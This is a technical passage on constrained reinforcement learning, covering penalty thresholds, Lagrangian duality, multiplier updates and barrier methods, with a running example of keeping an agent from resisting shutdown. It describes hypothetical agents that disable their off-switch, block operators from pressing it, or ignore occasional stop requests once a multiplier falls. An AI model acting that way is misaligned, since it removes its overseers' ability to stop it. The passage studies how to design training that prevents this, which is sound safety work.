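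Massiani and colleagues give an example where the continuous-time version of their threshold is exact, so the exponential growth isn't just slack in the proof. A robot on a shelf loses one unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains one while it is falling off the near end. Crossing the shelf takes 5 time units, and a reward $t$ time units away counts for $e^{-t/\tau}$ of its value. With $\tau = 1$, the required penalty is 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 time unit and 295 if it lasts 5.

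A more patient agent usually needs a smaller penalty, but not always. For the robot whose fall lasts 1 time unit, the threshold drops from about 4,400 at $\tau = 0.1$ to about 4.2 at $\tau = 1.5$. It then rises towards 6 as $\tau$ increases further, because a more patient robot gives more weight to the drawbacks of the long trip across the shelf. The discount factor also determines what counts as good work, so a designer can't adjust it freely to make a penalty effective.

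It is usually better to shorten the delay before the penalty. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earlier one. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) adds that if only failure is penalised, the smallest sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the longest path through doomed states. The paper also reports that starting the penalty earlier can reduce the size needed.

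Applied to an agent that disables its switch 50 steps before anyone presses it, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the arithmetic is as follows:

- If the agent keeps earning reward and pays only when the press fails, the threshold is 2,150.
- If its task reward stops once it has disabled the switch, the threshold is 216.
- If the tripwire detects the disabling at once but the run continues with full rewards, the threshold is about 11.
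- If the tripwire detects the disabling at once and ends the run, the threshold is 2.1.

Rewards in doomed states matter for the same reason, even when their designer meant well. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When only the target state earned reward, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite instead earned a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover could still collect the reward as it passed. A third design, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136 because it made some safe states less attractive than doomed ones.

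### What the theorem assumes

The formula assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the time to failure from a doomed state has an upper bound, and that every run starts in the viability kernel.

Without determinism, the formula can give a threshold that is far too small. Suppose an action earns 1 at each step and has a one in a thousand chance of causing an immediate failure that ends the run, while the safe alternative earns nothing. Because failure is immediate, $T = 0$ and the formula gives a threshold of 2.1. But each use of the action is worth $1 - p/1000$ on average, so the penalty $p$ must exceed 1,000 to deter the agent. The ratio threshold for finite problems is correct here because it divides by the expected number of violations.

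Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to uncertain dynamics if the agent can still avoid failure from some states, whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend limiting risk instead. If that limit is above zero, however, penalties and constraints are generally no longer equivalent.

In a finite deterministic system, the time to failure from a doomed state is always bounded, because the agent can visit each doomed state only once. If it could return to one, it could repeat the same loop forever and never fail, so the state would not be doomed. In a continuous system, the delay may have no upper limit. Every finite penalty may then be too small, because the agent may be able to choose a violation so far ahead that discounting makes its penalty negligible. Standard models of walking robots predict falls that are inevitable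 but take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the models near the edge of the kernel, since real robots either recover within a couple of steps or fall.

For a shutdown switch, the delay depends on when the operators test it. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step while the switch is disabled, and a failed test carries a penalty of $p$ and ends the run. If the test always comes on the hundredth step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold is about 340,000. If the operators instead test with a probability of 1% at each step, the average wait is still 100 steps, but the agent's expected reward per step is $1 - p/100$, so the threshold is only 100, whatever the discount factor. Nearly all the deterrence comes from the chance of an early test. The theorem's assumption fails here because the random delay has no upper bound, but the threshold is still finite.

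If the run starts in a doomed state, no policy satisfies the hard constraint. The penalised problem still has a solution, but the designer may not want it. Discounting shrinks later penalties, so a large coefficient pushes the agent to postpone the failure for as long as it can. An agent with an irreparably broken switch could postpone the failure by preventing its operators from pressing the switch.

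Raising the penalty without limit doesn't help here either. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case limit on cost, proves that an infinite penalty makes the optimal policy comply with probability one, provided the best achievable return is finite. But if no policy can comply, every policy scores minus infinity. The paper therefore sets the cost limit from runs of an existing model, so that at least those runs are known to meet it.

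The proof relies on the penalty lowering the values of doomed states without changing those of viable states. A neural network that approximates both can't keep the two sets of values independent, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

### When no policy can rule out a violation

In some environments, every policy has some chance of violating the constraint, for example because a stop signal may get lost or a robot's brakes may slip. No policy can then satisfy a ban on violations, so the natural substitute is to make violations as unlikely as possible. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) takes this approach to planning problems with an infinite penalty for getting stuck. It defines the best policy as the one most likely to reach the goal, and breaks ties by lowest expected cost.

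Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a finite penalty that makes the agent minimise the probability of an unsafe ending. Their tasks have no discounting. Each run ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and some terminal states are unsafe. Rewards elsewhere lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. The answer depends on two properties of the environment:

- The *diameter* $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
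- The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

Taken literally, $C$ would be zero whenever two different policies were equally safe, so the definition only makes sense for pairs that differ in safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues then define the Minmax penalty as the reward

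$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

By the theorem, if the reward for entering unsafe states is below $\bar R_{\min}$, every optimal policy is as safe as possible. If it is above $\bar R_{\min}$, every optimal policy is unsafe, whatever the other rewards are.

The first half follows from the same kind of ratio as before, at least when the range of rewards includes zero. A riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in ordinary reward over the safest one, and in the state where the two differ most, it is at least $C$ more likely to end badly. A penalty larger than $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D/C$ therefore makes the riskier policy worse than the safest one in that state.

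Their chain example illustrates these quantities. From the start state, one action leads towards the goal through an intermediate state, and the other leads directly to the unsafe state. Each step costs 1. Each move slips with probability $u$. A slip at the start has the effect of the other action, and a slip in the intermediate state leaves the agent there to try again.

Without slips, the safe route costs 2, so the agent takes it only if the penalty for an unsafe ending exceeds 2. The formula also gives 2, since $D = 2$ and $C = 1$. When $u = 0.25$, controllability falls to 0.5 and the formula gives 4, but calculating the threshold directly gives about 2.33. Before the penalty is counted, the cautious action costs 1.75 on average and the reckless one about 0.58. The cautious action lowers the probability of an unsafe ending from 75% to 25%, so the threshold is $(1.75 - 0.58)/0.5$.

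| Slip probability | True threshold, $1 + 1/(1-u)$ | Minmax formula, $2/(1-2u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 2.82 | 20 |

The second half of the theorem is therefore false as stated. At $u = 0.25$, a penalty of 3 is smaller than the Minmax penalty but still makes the safest policy optimal. Even the least favourable rewards between $-1$ and 0 would raise this chain's threshold only to about 2.83.

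The same is true in an even simpler task. Suppose one action leads straight to the goal and earns 1, and another leads straight to an unsafe state. The formula gives a Minmax penalty of $-1$, but the agent needs no penalty, because going to the goal is the better choice even if the unsafe state earns 0.

The formula is best treated as an upper estimate of the penalty needed, and it can be much higher than necessary when the agent has little control over the outcome. The theorem also covers only violations that end the run. It does not apply to an agent that disables its switch and keeps working, unless training stops the run at that point.

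## Lagrangian duality and why a tolerated risk level changes the answer

When no policy can rule out a violation, a designer may have to set a small positive risk budget instead of zero. Every penalty coefficient above the threshold gives the right behaviour when the budget is zero, but often no coefficient does when it is positive. This can happen even though a well-known theorem shows that the constrained problem and the best penalised problem have the same optimal value.

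### The constrained problem as a linear program

The theory describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite problem, the occupancy of a policy is

$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for that action and $c(s,a)$ the expected number of violations it causes. The return $J(\pi)$ is then the sum of $r(s,a)\rho(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and the discounted violation count $N_\gamma(\pi)$ is the sum of $c(s,a)\rho(s,a)$.

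Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy of some policy, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, the constrained problem with budget $b$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \le b,\\
& \sum_a \rho(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s,\\
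& \rho(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective and all the constraints are linear in $\rho$, so this is a linear program. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this program and recovers a policy from its solution by choosing each action in a state with probability proportional to its occupancy.

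The return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the agent earns 1 only if it chooses "go" twice in a row, and choosing "stop" ends the run. Without discounting, a policy that always goes earns 1 and a policy that always stops earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes half the time at each step and earns only 1/4. Averaging their occupancies gives a policy that goes half the time at the first step and always at the second, because only the always-go policy reaches the second step. This policy earns 1/2, the average of the two returns.

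### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on violations:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(N_\gamma(\pi) - b\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is the penalised objective with coefficient $\lambda$, plus a constant $\lambda b$ that does not change which policy is best. The penalty is a weighted-sum penalty, not a rectified one.

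Let $d(\lambda)$ be the largest value of $L(\pi,\lambda)$ over all policies. Any compliant policy has $N_\gamma(\pi) \le b$, so its $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is at least its return, and $d(\lambda)$ is therefore at least the best compliant return. The duality gap is the smallest value of $d(\lambda)$ minus the best compliant return.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible. Like the proof of the exact-penalty theorem for convex problems, their proof shows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit, but it does so by mixing the occupancies of two policies. The result also covers continuous states and actions. In a finite problem, it follows directly from the duality theorem for linear programs.

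The theorem assumes the agent can use any policy, but a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match every policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\varepsilon$ in each state. They bound the resulting loss by a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ times that constant when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. They also concede that many networks in use do not meet this standard, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

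One test of the theory used a grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when each penalised problem was solved exactly, but shrank more slowly with a single gradient step instead.

### A zero gap without a working penalty

A zero duality gap means the two problems have the same optimal value. A designer needs them to have the same optimal policies, and an example from Massiani and colleagues shows that equal values can fall far short of guaranteeing this.

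An agent chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky action, which earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget for discounted failures is 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $\theta$, its expected reward is $\theta$ and its expected discounted failure count is $0.1\theta$. The best policy within budget therefore has $\theta = 0.1$.

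With a penalty of $p$ for failure, the agent's score is

$$\theta - 0.1\,p\,\theta = \theta\left(1 - \frac{p}{10}\right).$$

Below $p = 10$ the agent always takes the risky action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 the score is zero for every $\theta$. The multiplier is 10 and the duality gap is zero, but an agent trained with the correct penalty may fail every time, never, or anything in between. (This treats the decision as a single choice, as Massiani and colleagues do. If the agent can choose again at each step until it takes the risky action, the best probability is 1/11, and the tie at 10 remains.)

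The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that could gain 10 units of reward by ignoring a stop request. In that example, any penalty above 10 worked because the designer wanted no violations. In the new example, the multiplier is 10 for any budget strictly between 0 and 0.1, so a designer who tightened the budget from 0.05 to 0.01 would have no reason to change the penalty.

If we plot each policy with its violation count on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis, the points in a finite problem fill a convex polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. Maximising a penalised score means sliding a line of slope $p$ upwards until it last touches the polygon. For most slopes it last touches a single corner, but for a few critical slopes it touches a whole edge. With a budget of zero, the solution is a corner on the far left, which every steep enough line touches last.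 With a positive budget, the solution usually lies partway along an edge, and the only line that last touches the polygon there also touches the rest of that edge.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often needs a random policy. If the random policy is also optimal for the penalised problem, it must tie with a deterministic one. The same four researchers had earlier proved the zero-gap theorem, and in this paper they warn that someone who knows the optimal multiplier may still know little about the optimal policy.

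One way to break the tie is to use a rectified penalty on the *average* failure count. In the example, $\theta - p\max(0,\,0.1\theta - 0.01)$ is largest at $\theta = 0.1$ for every $p$ above 10. But the designer can't build this penalty into the reward for individual actions, because whether a failure exceeds the budget depends on all the other runs. The training algorithm has to estimate the average over a batch of runs and apply the penalty to that estimate, as Milosevic and colleagues did.

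The other way is to reward randomness. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, so that each coefficient has a unique best policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) similarly obtains uniqueness for language models, with an objective that keeps the model close to a reference policy. But the coefficient can still be hard to set. If the entropy bonus in the example has a weight of 0.01, a penalty of about 10.22 gives $\theta = 0.1$, while a penalty of 10, about 2% lower, gives $\theta = 0.5$, which is five times the risk.

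### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Designers rarely know the multiplier in advance, so many algorithms adjust it as training proceeds. The update comes from the function $d(\lambda)$. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the best policy at the current multiplier. Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes that policy's score at the rate $b - N_\gamma(\pi_\lambda)$, and if the best policy is unique, $d$ changes at the same rate. The algorithm wants to make $d$ as small as possible, so it takes a step of size $\eta$ against this slope and keeps the multiplier from going negative:

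$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(N_\gamma(\pi_\lambda) - b)\bigr).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and updating the multiplier, which rises when violations exceed the budget and falls when they are below it.

In the two-action example with $\eta = 1$, a multiplier just below 10 produces a policy that always takes the risky action. Its cost is 0.1, which is 0.09 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.09 and the next policy is safe. Each safe round lowers the multiplier by 0.01, so after about nine of them it drops below 10 and the risky policy returns. One round in ten is risky, so the average cost over all rounds equals the budget of 0.01. But each individual policy either exceeds the budget or uses none of it, and the one the designer ends up with depends on when training stops.

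Lu and colleagues found this oscillation in a standard algorithm on a constrained problem with just two actions. The usual guarantees apply to a mixture, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random for deployment. Lu and colleagues point out that such a mixture meets the constraint only on average over the random pick. In the example, operators would have a one in ten chance of deploying a policy that always fails. The paper's regularised method has a guarantee for the final policy, which in finite problems gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and of the limit after a number of policy updates that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$.

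### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and build it into the deployed agent. In their motivating example, a patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but must leave the base at once. The best policy chooses between the two moves available in each place with equal probability.

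No fixed weights produce this policy reliably. Suppose time at the base is worth 1 per step. If time in each region is worth less than 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can, so it spends half its time there and too little in the two regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy is equally good.

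The remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns how to act for many multiplier values. After deployment, the update rule keeps running and the agent switches behaviour as the multipliers change. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. In the patrol example, the agent's average time in the region was exactly one third, although none of the policies it switched between met the requirement on its own. In a larger test with four regions and quotas of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every quota.

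Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof requires a strictly feasible policy.

This solution works well for a patrol, but it is a problem for a shutdown rule because the multiplier falls each time the agent complies, so a long record of obedience eventually makes a violation worthwhile. With a budget of 1%, the agent that can gain 10 by ignoring a stop request would ignore about one request in a hundred, and operators who watched the previous 99 would have seen perfect compliance. A long-run average also doesn't protect against an irreversible violation, such as disabling the switch.

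### Limits on single runs

A designer can limit the total cost of each run instead of the average over runs. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the accumulated cost to the state, so the agent can track how much of its allowance it has used. They penalise any run whose total cost $D$ exceeds a limit $C$, and such a run loses $\lambda D$ in all. They divide each penalty by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. This removes the cause of the exponential thresholds for delayed failures, but the raw penalties get large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty at step 50 is 194 times as large as at the start.

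Let $\Delta$ be the extra return the agent could earn by ignoring the limit entirely, compared with the best policy that never exceeds it. By the same argument as for approximate compliance, the best penalised policy has an expected penalty of at most $\Delta$. Every run that exceeds the limit loses more than $\lambda C$, which gives

$$\Pr(D > C) \le \frac{\Delta}{\lambda C}.$$

A penalty coefficient of $\Delta/(\alpha C)$ is enough to keep the probability of exceeding the limit at or below $\alpha$. If $\Delta = 10$, $C = 5$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the coefficient is 200. The resulting policy keeps this probability within $\alpha$ but may be more cautious than necessary.

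Jiang and colleagues also prove that if every run over the limit incurs the same fixed penalty, the best penalised policy is the best policy for *some* tolerated risk $\alpha$. However, the designer chooses the penalty and has to accept the $\alpha$ that results. For the agent facing a single stop request, the risk jumps from 100% to zero at a penalty of 10, so no penalty reliably gives a risk of 1%.

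Another bound covers limits on expected cost. Its coefficient is $\Delta$ divided by the difference between $C$ and the largest expected cost that any policy can incur in runs within the limit. If some policy can incur a cost of exactly $C$ on every run, that difference is zero and the bound gives no finite coefficient.

Both bounds also divide by zero when $C = 0$. For a shutdown rule, counting violations avoids this problem and recovers the earlier bound of $\Delta/\lambda$ on the probability of a violation.

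### A budget of zero

A strict shutdown rule sets the budget to zero, so no policy is strictly feasible. Much of the theory assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls this assumption "mild in practice", and *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes it as trivially true in many practical problems. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues and the guarantee for state augmentation both rely on it, so neither applies as stated.

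Finite problems don't need the assumption, because a linear program with a finite optimum has finite multipliers whether or not any policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The penalty threshold $p^*$ for finite problems gives the same result directly. For every $\lambda$ at or above $p^*$, the best penalised score equals the return of the best violation-free policy, so the gap is zero and each such $\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier.

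The set of optimal multipliers therefore has no upper bound. When a strictly feasible point exists, the set is bounded, as *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) shows for convex problems. A fixed penalty works at budget zero because the designer can choose from an unlimited range of coefficients. Massiani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of behaviour. In their deterministic setting, banning failure is equivalent to removing certain actions in certain states, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimal policy.

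Outside finite problems, the duality gap can be zero even when no multiplier is optimal. For example, if an overrun of $x$ gains $10\sqrt{x}$ and incurs a penalty of $px$, the agent's best score is $25/p$ for any $p$ of 5 or more. That score approaches the compliant score of zero as $p$ grows but never reaches it.

The multiplier update also behaves differently at budget zero. With $b = 0$ it becomes

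$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta N_\gamma) = \lambda + \eta N_\gamma,$$

and since $N_\gamma$ is never negative, the multiplier can never fall. It rises while violations continue and stops once they do. In the stop-request example with $\eta = 1$, it climbs by 1 per round until it passes 10, and from then on the agent complies. There is no oscillation, because no unused allowance accumulates.

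This ratchet raises the multiplier only after violations, which is a drawback when they are rare and serious. For the earlier shortcut, which earns one unit and has a one in a thousand chance of disabling the off-switch, the threshold is 1,000. If the algorithm updates after every run with $\eta = 1$ and little discounting, the agent has to disable its switch about 1,000 times, over about a million runs, before the multiplier is high enough. A larger step reduces the number of violations but may overshoot the threshold, and later updates cannot lower the multiplier. If exploration keeps causing occasional violations, the multiplier rises without limit.

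Algorithms often cap the multiplier to keep it from growing without bound. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) restricts it to a range known to contain the optimal value. The usual formula for such a cap divides by the margin by which a strictly feasible policy stays under the budget, and that margin is zero when the budget is zero. The designer would have to estimate the cap from the penalty threshold instead. A tiny positive budget would let the multiplier fall, but it would also bring back the cycle of compliance and violation. With a budget of 0.001, the agent would ignore about one stop request in a thousand.

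An agent that learns from limited data can also break the limit because of estimation errors. Bai and colleagues guarantee "zero constraint violation" by training against a slightly stricter limit, which leaves a margin for those errors. A designer can't do this with a budget of zero, because no stricter limit exists. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that without strict feasibility, learning from recorded data cannot in general ensure zero violation. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out success in a problem where the designer already knows which actions are safe.

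### When uncertainty opens a gap

The discussion so far assumes that the designer knows the dynamics, or at least that the agent has trained in the environment where it will work. A designer who is less sure may want the limit to hold under every plausible version of the dynamics. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give an example where this requirement creates a duality gap.

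The example has two states, which we can think of as work, which earns 1 per step, and a check-in, during which operators could stop the agent. While working, the agent can carry on or attempt a check-in. An attempt fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after a check-in the agent returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5. The rule requires a minimum amount of discounted check-in time even if attempts fail as often as possible, and the designer also judges the agent's work by its worst case.

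If the failure probability were known, discounted work time and check-in time would add up to 2, and the trade-off between them would be a straight line. When it is unknown, the worst case for check-ins is that attempts usually fail, and the worst case for work is that they usually succeed. These can't both happen, and combining them bends the trade-off inwards.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a required check-in time of 1, but that number is not meaningful because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. Their formulas do give a real gap at lower requirements. For a requirement of 1/9, the best policy attempts a check-in with probability 8/17 and earns 1.7. The smallest Lagrangian bound is 19/11 (about 1.727), so the gap is about 0.027.

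This small gap has a large effect on behaviour. If the designer rewards check-ins with a weight below 27/11, the agent never attempts one. Above 27/11, it attempts one at every opportunity. At exactly 27/11, these two extremes tie, and both score higher than the correct policy. No weight makes the correct policy optimal here, whereas in the example with known dynamics it was one of the tied optima.

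Ma and colleagues point out that other researchers had restored a zero duality gap by changing the problem so that the agent picks a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round. Their own algorithm uses no multiplier. It updates the policy to reduce the constraint violation whenever that violation exceeds a tolerance, and otherwise to increase the reward. In a grid world whose floor might be slippery, it learned a longer, safer route, while a version that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one.

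The strictest attainable requirement, 2/9, is again the easy case. Only the policy that attempts a check-in every time meets it, with no room to spare. The gap is zero, and every weight above 27/11 gives that policy.

A duality gap can also appear with known dynamics if the limit applies to the worst moment of a run instead of the total cost. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues prove this in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for a two-state problem, even though a strictly feasible policy exists. The highest cost in a run isn't a weighted sum of occupancies, so the linear program no longer describes the problem. The gap matters to a designer who tolerates brief delays in stopping but not long ones. If a rule tolerates no violations, limiting the worst moment is the same as limiting the total, since one is zero exactly when the other is.

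## Barrier methods and the need for a safety margin

A penalty lowers a policy's score for violations but doesn't rule them out, so a training run may pass through many violating policies before it settles on a compliant one. A barrier method is meant to keep the whole search inside the limit. It adds a term that lowers the score without bound as a policy approaches the limit from the compliant side, so a search that starts inside and takes small enough steps never crosses it. The method needs some room inside the limit, but a shutdown rule that allows no violations leaves no room, because a policy can't have fewer than zero violations.

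### Approaching the limit from inside

The usual choice is the logarithmic barrier. To maximise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le b$, the method maximises

$$f(x) + \mu \log\bigl(b - g(x)\bigr),$$

where $\mu > 0$ is the barrier weight and $b - g(x)$ is the slack, the room left before the limit. As the slack shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls to minus infinity. Beyond the limit it is undefined.

Take the overrun that earns $10x$, with a tolerance of 0.1. The objective becomes $10x + \mu\log(0.1 - x)$, with slope $10 - \mu/(0.1 - x)$. For any weight up to 1, the slope is zero at

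$$x = 0.1 - \frac{\mu}{10}.$$

A weight of 0.5 gives an overrun of 0.05, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.09, and a weight of 0.01 gives 0.099. As $\mu$ shrinks, these solutions trace a path, called the central path, that ends at the constrained solution, 0.1.

No positive weight gives exactly 0.1, just as no finite quadratic penalty eliminated the overrun in the earlier example. The quadratic penalty leaves the agent slightly over the limit, while the barrier leaves it slightly under and reduces its return (here, by exactly $\mu$).

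At the barrier solution, the slope of the gain equals $\mu$ divided by the slack, and this ratio estimates the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the ratio is $\mu/(\mu/10) = 10$, which is exactly the multiplier. With the curved gain $10x - 5x^2$, whose multiplier is 9, the estimate is about 9.11 at $\mu = 0.1$ and 9.01 at $\mu = 0.01$. In a convex problem, a designer could use this estimate to choose the coefficient of a rectified penalty.

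### A limit of zero has no inside

With a tolerance of zero, the barrier term is $\mu\log(-x)$, where $x$ is the expected number of violations. Since $x$ can't be negative, the term has no finite value for any policy. Other barrier functions also fail, because every compliant policy sits exactly on the limit, where the penalty is infinite. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* accordingly lists a strictly feasible point among the assumptions of interior-point methods, which include barrier methods. A barrier needs such a point even in finite problems, where duality holds without one.

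The designer therefore has to replace the ban with a limit that the agent can satisfy with room to spare. One option is a physical margin, such as a rule that a robot must stay at least a metre from the panel that controls its off-switch. This rules out some actions the original rule allowed, such as approaching the panel to repair it. It also misses some violations, since a robot at that distance can still block or ignore stop requests.

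The other option is a small risk budget, which still counts violations but allows a few. Suppose the agent gains 10 by ignoring a stop request, and the designer tolerates a probability $q$ of ignoring it of up to 0.01. The barrier objective is $10q + \mu\log(0.01 - q)$. For barrier weights $\mu$ up to 0.1, the best policy has $q = 0.01 - \mu/10$. A fixed penalty per violation can't reliably produce such a policy. But the designer has given up the ban, because the agent deliberately ignores some requests and uses more of the budget as $\mu$ shrinks.

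If the weight is 0.1 or more, however, the agent never ignores a request. The reason applies to finite problems generally. For any violation count $N$ below the budget $b$,

$$\mu\log(b - N) \le \mu\log b - \frac{\mu}{b}N,$$

so the barrier deters violations at least as strongly as an ordinary penalty with coefficient $\mu/b$. If $\mu/b$ exceeds the threshold $p^*$, every violating policy scores worse than the best compliant one. A barrier around a small budget can therefore enforce a complete ban, provided the designer keeps the weight high. Choosing that weight requires an estimate of $p^*$, which a plain penalty needs too, and the usual practice of shrinking $\mu$ towards zero would undo the ban.

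### Barriers in reinforcement learning

Interior-point policy optimisation, which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) introduced in *IPO*, was an early use of the method in reinforcement learning. They added a logarithmic barrier on expected cumulative cost to PPO's objective and argued that, with $m$ constraints, the barrier reduces the optimal value by at most $m\mu$ if the optimal policy is strictly feasible. Their proof assumes that any point where the Lagrangian has zero gradient is its optimum, which is true for convex problems but not, in general, for neural networks.

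In one of their tests, a simulated robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs, with a limit of one bomb per run on average. The barrier method's agent hit about 0.25 per run, while an agent trained with a rival method, constrained policy optimization, hit about 1. Both earned almost as much reward as agents trained without the constraint, so in this task the barrier method's agent lost very little reward by staying well below the limit. Smaller barrier weights increased both the reward and the quantity being limited. Liu and colleagues suggested a binary search for a weight that meets the limit, although in theory every weight should meet it.

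In a later and much less favourable comparison, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested the method on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The final cost exceeded the limit on eight, often only slightly, and reached 34.7 on the worst. The paper's own method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and adds a correction whenever cost exceeds the limit, kept the final cost below 25 on all nine.

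A barrier can fail in practice in several ways. Belouadah and colleagues point out that training must start from a policy inside the limit, which a newly initialised network may not be. A gradient step also has a finite length, so it can jump over the barrier to a point where the logarithm is undefined. And the algorithm can only estimate the slack from a limited number of runs.

In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), Ni and Kamgarpour address these problems by starting from a known safe policy and shortening the steps as the slack shrinks. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, every policy visited during training meets the limit with high probability. With other settings fixed, the number of runs their analysis requires for an accurate gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so cutting the slack to a tenth requires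 10,000 times as many runs. This is a serious obstacle for a shutdown rule, because the slack can never be larger than the risk budget. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the algorithm stops if the lower estimate of the slack ever reaches zero, because it can't guarantee that any step is safe.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only each policy's expected cost. Individual runs can still violate the rule during training.

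### Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization

A barrier with a fixed weight always keeps the agent from reaching the best compliant policy. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) avoids this bias by leaving the objective unchanged and using the barrier to limit each update. Each update can reach only safe policies, but successive updates can bring the policy as close to the limit as the reward justifies.

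Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization, or C3PO, is a simpler version of this idea from the same researchers. It tries to keep the expected cumulative cost $C(\pi)$ below a limit $d$. Before each update, the algorithm computes the current policy's remaining budget, $b = d - C(\pi_k)$, and allows the update to raise the expected cost by at most a fraction $w$ of that budget. Milosevic and colleagues used $w = 0.05$ in their experiments. With a limit of 25, the next update may therefore raise the cost by 1 if the current cost is 5, but by only 0.05 if it is 24. If every update used its full allowance, about 1% of the original budget would remain after 90 updates.

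The algorithm enforces this allowance with its rectified penalty, which is exact in the idealised convex case:

$$\kappa\max\bigl(0,\; \Delta C - wb\bigr),$$

where $\Delta C$ is the predicted increase in cost and $\kappa$ is the penalty coefficient. When the policy is already over the limit, $b$ is negative, and the algorithm replaces $wb$ with $b$, so that the penalty disappears only if the update removes the whole excess. Unlike a logarithmic barrier, C3PO can therefore start outside the limit and recover.

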